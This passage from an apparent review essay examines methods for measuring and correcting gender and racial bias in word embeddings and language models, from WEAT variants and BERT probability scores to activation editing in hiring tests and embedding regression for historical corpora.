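| Manzini and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.19 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
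| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Their measure has the highest correlations by decade, but each is calculated from only ten points, too few to distinguish 0.83 from 0.76. It does worse than three of the older scores on gender in individual professions. A historian interested in particular occupations would do better with Garg and colleagues' cosines.

The negative correlations probably come from the flaw in MAC, the measure of Manzini and colleagues, which pools the groups instead of comparing them. The near-zero correlations in the first two rows are harder to explain. Bommasani and Liang blame principal component analysis, which both measures use to find the gender direction, while the more successful measures use averages. Direct bias, the measure of Bolukbasi and colleagues, has another weakness, because it ignores whether a word leans female or male. A historian needs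 to know that, though an engineer who wants every occupation at zero does not. Still, RIPA records which way a word leans and did hardly better, so this weakness can't fully explain the near-zero correlations.

### The debiasing test

Bommasani and Liang also tested eight corrected embeddings, covering gender, race and religion. Each correction had improved the score its developers targeted. By Bommasani and Liang's measure, with equal association as the reference, only the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues helped, reducing bias from 0.011 to 0.004. They write that the other seven amplified bias, although one score stayed at 0.018 and another rose only from 0.023 to 0.024. Some increases were large. Manzini and colleagues' version of hard debiasing more than tripled the score for religion, from 0.023 to 0.074.

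Part of the increase may come from the formula. Cosines of 0.06 and 0.03 differ by just 0.03, but they give a bias of 0.33, more than the 0.23 for "nurse". A correction that pushes words away from every group reduces the total similarity, which can raise the score even if the difference between the groups stays the same.

The one success is also less reassuring than it looks, because this measure compares cosines and hard debiasing makes cosines equal by construction. The measure doesn't detect the traces of gender that Gonen and Goldberg found in vectors corrected by the same method. So a measure can do well on most of the eight standards and still miss the kind of bias that worries an engineer.

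### One validation or two?

Swinger and colleagues suggest that social scientists can use their program to study human bias, and that engineers can treat its findings as red flags, or a lack of findings as a "green light" for using an embedding. The red flags seem useful to both, but the green light is riskier because the program finds only groups with distinctive names. It found no distinct group of Asian Americans from first names, though it did from surnames. In the debiased embedding, the name groups that were most male had no significant associations, yet gender was still easy to recover from other words.

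Agreement with employment figures isn't enough to show that a measure suits either use. In Wikipedia, "librarian" leans male by Bommasani and Liang's text measures, although most American librarians are women. They explain that Wikipedia mostly mentions holders of high posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, who have historically been men. In Sutton and colleagues' vectors, "secretary" is among the most male occupations, probably because newswire often mentions secretaries of state. A historian should want a measure to detect these leanings, even though they lower the correlation with employment. An engineer can conclude from a high correlation that the vectors contain occupational patterns, but not that an application will treat anyone unfairly, and such scores are only weakly linked to how applications behave.

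In the version published in 2024, Bommasani and Liang are cautious about both uses. They call the measure's value for social science "underexplored", and they deliberately give no procedure for minimising the measured bias, because they doubt that doing so would make technology less harmful. They cite the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That danger is specific to the downstream use, because developers can tune an embedding until it scores well, while old newspapers were not written to improve a bias score.

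The two uses can share a formula, but each needs its own evidence that the formula works. For a historian, the most relevant evidence is a comparison of the scores with the judgments of people who have read passages from the corpus. Bommasani and Liang made such a comparison for their counts but not for their embedding measure. An engineer needs to compare the scores with an application's errors.

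### Correcting the classifier instead

Engineers can also leave the vectors biased and correct the program. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, did this for classifiers that predict people's occupations. Their method needs no record of anyone's gender or race, because the vectors of people's names already carry much of that information. During training, it penalises the classifier if its confidence in the right answer varies with the name. For each occupation, one version of the penalty is the size of the covariance

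mean of (pᵢ − p̄)(nᵢ − n̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to person i's true occupation, nᵢ is the vector of the person's name, and p̄ and n̄ are the averages for that occupation. The classifier does not need the names once it is trained.

Suppose there are two female and two male surgeons, and each name vector has a single entry, 1 for the women and −1 for the men. If the classifier gives the women a probability of 0.6 and the men 0.8, the covariance is −0.1, and training can bring it closer to zero by narrowing the gap between the two probabilities. If a correction had given all four names the same vector, the covariance would be zero, and the classifier would still give the men the higher probability.

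The results depend heavily on the data. Romanov and colleagues measured the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly recognised their occupation. In a task predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, this version of the penalty reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.163 and hardly affected accuracy. But those records contained no names, so the researchers assigned names by race and gender, which made the names unusually informative. With real names and online biographies, the best result was a drop from 0.173 to 0.165. Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, without any penalty, lowered the gap to 0.111.

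Romanov and colleagues did not try the method with a debiased embedding. Names in the hard-debiased Google News vectors still separate partly by gender, so the penalty would probably keep some of its effect. Correcting the name vectors more thoroughly would reduce that effect.

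## How have the two uses carried over to language models?

The WEAT and hard debiasing both start from a finished table with one vector for each word. A language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but its later layers recompute that vector from the rest of the sentence. "Nurse" ends up with one vector in "the nurse took her coat" and another in "the nurse shark swam off", so there is no single cosine between "nurse" and "she" to measure. Even if the initial table is corrected, the later layers can still infer a person's gender from the other words.

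The number of possible scores grows quickly. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, consider a WEAT with four lists of five words in which each word occurs in just two sentences. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose one vector for each word, and each can give a different effect size. Researchers also have to choose which layer to take the vectors from. Companies that sell chat models often don't let anyone see the vectors.

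### The WEAT in template sentences

The first solution kept the WEAT's formula but replaced its words with sentences. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into short templates with little meaning, such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there", and compared the vectors of whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and ran it on seven sentence encoders, from an average of GloVe vectors to the language models ELMo, GPT and BERT.

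For careers and family, the effect size was 1.74 with averaged GloVe vectors, 0.08 with BERT and −0.38 with ELMo. The newer models' lower scores don't show that they are free of gender bias, because when May and colleagues used single words instead of sentences, the test also found no significant preference for flowers over insects in either model. They warn that the SEAT can detect bias but not its absence.

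The p-values were also erratic. Mathematics versus arts and science versus arts are nearly the same test, yet the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT. May and colleagues suspect that cosine similarity may not suit these models, or that the templates are less neutral than they look. The sentence versions tended to produce smaller effects than the word versions but more significant results, probably in part because the permutation test counts every sentence as a separate item. Five templates turn eight names into forty items without adding a name.

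Sentences allow tests that single words don't. Psychologists have found that people consider women who clearly succeed in a male-dominated job less likeable than equally successful men. May and colleagues looked for this bias with sentences such as "Katie is an engineer with superior technical skills", but found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests.

*Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of these methods, describes a variant by Tan and Celis that uses the same kind of template but takes only the vector of the word of interest, so that the rest of the sentence interferes less.

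### Asking the model to fill a blank

BERT's developers trained it to guess missing words, so researchers can measure its associations without using cosines. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a score based on BERT's own probabilities:

1. Give BERT "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
2. Blank out "programmer" as well, and record the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___".
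3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for "she", and subtract.

In an invented example, "he" has a probability of 0.6 with "programmer" and 0.4 without it, while "she" has 0.1 with it and 0.2 without it. The score is log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3 ≈ 1.10. This has the same form as the difference between two PMI values, except that the probabilities come from a model rather than corpus counts. Step 2 matters because "he" is often more likely than "she" whatever the occupation.

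The table compares this score with cosine-based tests of the same associations. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 0.01 level.

| Association | BERT, cosines between sentences (May and colleagues) | BERT, cosines between words in templates (Kurita and colleagues) | BERT, word probabilities (Kurita and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects and pleasantness | 0.62* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
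| European-American, African-American people and pleasantness | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male, female and career, family | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.13* |

Kurita and colleagues take the last two columns as evidence that their score is more sensitive than the WEAT. But they changed the words as well as the formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. Many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical, so they used "he", "she", "black people" and "white people" instead of names. They also permuted the attribute words rather than the target words. BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African-American names, and with so few, even the ordinary WEAT on GloVe vectors found no significant racial bias.

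The score may also be skewed towards "he" for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Kurita and colleagues report that 88.5% of highly paid job titles were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", but so were 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. If nearly everything is more strongly associated with "he" in these templates, 88.5% is only moderately unusual.

To connect the score with an application, they trained a program on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, if either. The training data had equal numbers of male and female pronouns, but the program gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones. It was also more likely to choose "neither" for a female pronoun when the text's topic leaned male. They call this relationship a high correlation in the paper's introduction, but the rank correlation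 was only 0.21.

### Sampling real sentences

Templates cover a tiny part of the language a model can process. Guo and Caliskan note that BERT completes "Men excel in ___" with "science" and "Women excel in ___" with "sports", but gives "wit" for both "The man is known for his ___" and "The woman is known for her ___". Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) therefore takes sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. For each test, it draws a sentence for every word, computes the WEAT effect size from the words' vectors in those sentences, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then combines the results into a weighted average:

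combined effect size = Σ vᵢ dᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is its variance, and σ² is the variance between draws. For two draws with effect sizes of 1.0 and 0.2, variances of 0.1 and 0.3, and σ² = 0.1, the weights are 5 and 2.5, and the combined effect size is 0.73. Researchers use the same formula to combine separate studies of a medical treatment.

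The pooled effect was significant in every test, and ELMo was the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. But some significant effects ran against the stereotype. In a test that compared Mexican-American women with European-American men, the pooled effect size was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2. The significance means little because the 10,000 draws reuse the same few words in the same model. They are not independent studies, and with so many of them even a tiny average effect can appear significant. The spread of the effects is more informative because it shows how much one bias can vary from sentence to sentence.

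ELMo was the most biased model in Guo and Caliskan's tests, but it often scored below zero in May and colleagues' tests. Guo and Caliskan used each word's own vector in real comments, while May and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in a template. Because the results differed even though both teams tested the same kind of model with many of the same word lists, neither result can be treated as "the bias of ELMo".

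### Word associations from chat models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, needed no vectors or probabilities. They gave a chat model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. If X is the set of words that stereotypes connect with Julia and Y the set they connect with Ben, the score is

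bias = (share of Julia's words that are in X) + (share of Ben's words that are in Y) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In one response, GPT-4 matched "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. Because the score counts choices and not how strongly the model favours them, a slight but consistent preference can also produce a score of 1.

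Bai and colleagues found bias in 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The larger models tended to have higher bias scores. Yet GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on existing benchmarks. For instance, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Its developers had trained it to avoid openly prejudiced statements, but a model can show bias on the sorting task without making one.

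Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4's decisions. The model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings. For each one-point rise in the word-association score, the odds of a discriminatory decision multiplied by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. Scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models predicted the decisions less well. The correlation between those scores and the word associations was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when they averaged over the prompts for each stereotype.

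This is a stronger link between a bias test and behaviour than most of the earlier research on static embeddings found, but the study's design makes a strong link more likely. The decision task uses the same kinds of words as the association test, and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have matched its decision to its first answer. When Bai and colleagues asked for a yes or no about one person instead of a choice between two, GPT-4 was less biased. They recommend using the association test to find areas that need further investigation.

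### Does bias survive fine-tuning?

If a language model fine-tuned for downstream use inherits its bias from pre-training, correcting the pre-trained model once would help everyone who uses it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and three colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on recognising people's occupations from their biographies and detecting toxic comments.

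For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning with a version of Kurita and colleagues' score. They then applied SentDebias, which removes a gender subspace much as the neutralising step of hard debiasing removes a gender direction. After fine-tuning, they compared how often the program recognised women and men in each occupation.

SentDebias lowered the first score as intended, but the gaps after fine-tuning hardly changed. The program was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Even with the correction multiplied by 50, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the uncorrected model. A copy of RoBERTa that had never been pre-trained produced nearly the same pattern of gaps (a correlation of 0.93), so the bias for biographies could hardly have come from pre-training. For toxic comments, skipping pre-training slightly reduced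 the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as that against comments containing "gay".

The gaps followed the fine-tuning data much more closely. A 10% rise in women's share of an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% rise in the program's relative success at recognising women. Steed and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on that data. But balancing the numbers of women and men in each occupation did not help the pre-trained model, probably because the biographies still described female and male surgeons differently.

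The conclusion applies best to corrections that work like hard debiasing. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports better results from a different approach. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on one or more tasks while penalising bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it again on a new task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. Unlike subtracting a direction, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged, this approach retrains the layers that process the text.

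### Editing a model while it runs

Many developers now give a large model written instructions instead of fine-tuning it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such models on hiring decisions, using pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

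All the gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 favoured the white candidate when it divided an executive and a secretarial job between a white and a Black candidate. The two experiments used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to describe a model's racial bias as one quantity with one direction.

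To correct the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each position in the text:

1. Feed the model short invented applications, and average its activations separately for each group, such as women and men.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
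3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The same operation applies to race, and it leaves the model's other directions unchanged. For example, if women's applications average 4 along u and men's average 2, then b is 3, and an activation at 4.5 moves to 3. Hard debiasing would move it to 0, far from either group. Setting the component to zero worked for some models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

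| | Hard debiasing | Activation editing |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The stored vector of each neutral word, once | The activations at every position and layer, each time the model runs |
| Where the direction comes from | Ten pairs of words | Two groups of whole texts |
| New position along the direction | Zero | The midpoint between the groups |
| Exempt words | Those with gender in their definition | None |
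| Second step | Makes word pairs symmetric | None |

With no words exempted, the method resembles the "strong debiasing" that Prost and colleagues used on biographies. It also suits hiring, because the decision shouldn't require knowing whether an applicant is a woman.

In four open models, editing reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It had little effect on general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points, although the smaller Gemma-3 model's fell by 3.7. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

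The best evidence that the directions represent more than particular names comes from anonymous résumés. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to them, and the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although they had derived it from invented applications rather than these résumés. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, generalised less well. Nguyen and Tan removed a racial subspace from two smaller models and cut the bias by about half, but found that the correction worked poorly with differently worded prompts.

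Timing probably explains why subtracting a direction worked here but failed in RoBERTa. Steed and colleagues corrected the model before fine-tuning, which could then teach it the same associations again. Karvonen and Marks edited the model while it was making decisions, with no training afterwards. They also judged the edit by those decisions, so they didn't have to assume that a better score on the vectors would lead to fairer treatment. Their tests were simpler than real hiring because they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and they covered only two racial groups and two genders. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

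### Studying a corpus with a language model

In 2021, Antoniak and Mimno preferred static vectors for upstream research because their collections were too small to train a contextual model and a pre-trained one might bring in outside information. BERT's training text took up about 16 gigabytes, while their *New York Times* collection would take up roughly 40 megabytes. They also said static vectors are easier to analyse.

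Outside information could hide a real change in the text. Suppose a historian ran the CEAT with newspaper sentences in place of Reddit comments. The vector for "nurse" would depend partly on the newspaper and partly on what BERT had learned about nurses from Wikipedia and modern books. In the invented newspaper example, the female lean of "nurse" fell from 0.15 to 0.05. If BERT contributed a lean of 0.20 in both periods and counted for half of each score, the historian would get 0.175 and 0.125, a decline half as large as the real one.

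This matters less when the question is about modern text in general, which Guilbeault and colleagues studied with GPT-2. Chat models are a poor choice even for that, since their developers train them to answer differently from the texts they learned from. A chat model's results on the word-association test therefore reflect that training more than the culture that produced the texts.

Embedding regression, a method from political science, limits the problem without training a new embedding for each period. For every occurrence of "nurse", it averages the pre-trained static vectors of the surrounding words and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix A, which reduces the influence of very common words. It then uses these vectors as the outcome in a regression on the period, the author's party or anything else the researcher knows about each text. With only two periods, the estimated difference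 is

A (c̄₂ − c̄₁)

where c̄₁ and c̄₂ are the average context vectors in the two periods. If "nurse" has the same average context in both, the difference is zero, whatever biases the pre-trained vectors contain. Outside information therefore can't create a difference out of identical contexts, but it still affects how large a real difference appears and in which direction it points. Vectors from modern text would also misrepresent a context word such as "gay" or "computer" in a newspaper from 1930. The method needs only enough occurrences of the word under study, so it suits small collections, and the regression can provide a measure of uncertainty.

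A model trained only on historical text would keep out modern associations. Borenstein and three colleagues built a language model for historical documents that processes images of pages, which avoids errors in digitised text. A model trained on everything available from before 1914 could help describe that era, but its associations would come from thousands of publications, so a historian using it to compare two newspapers would again be mixing them with outside text. Comparing two periods would require two models trained in similar ways, each on enough text.

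Antoniak and Mimno's advice therefore still makes sense for a researcher who wants to attribute an association to one small collection alone. For a single word with many occurrences, embedding regression is a reasonable alternative if the pre-trained vectors suit the period. A researcher could even give Bai and colleagues' word lists to a large historical model, much like surveying people from the past. But the model would probably need further training on example questions and answers to follow the instructions, and examples written by people today could reintroduce modern associations.
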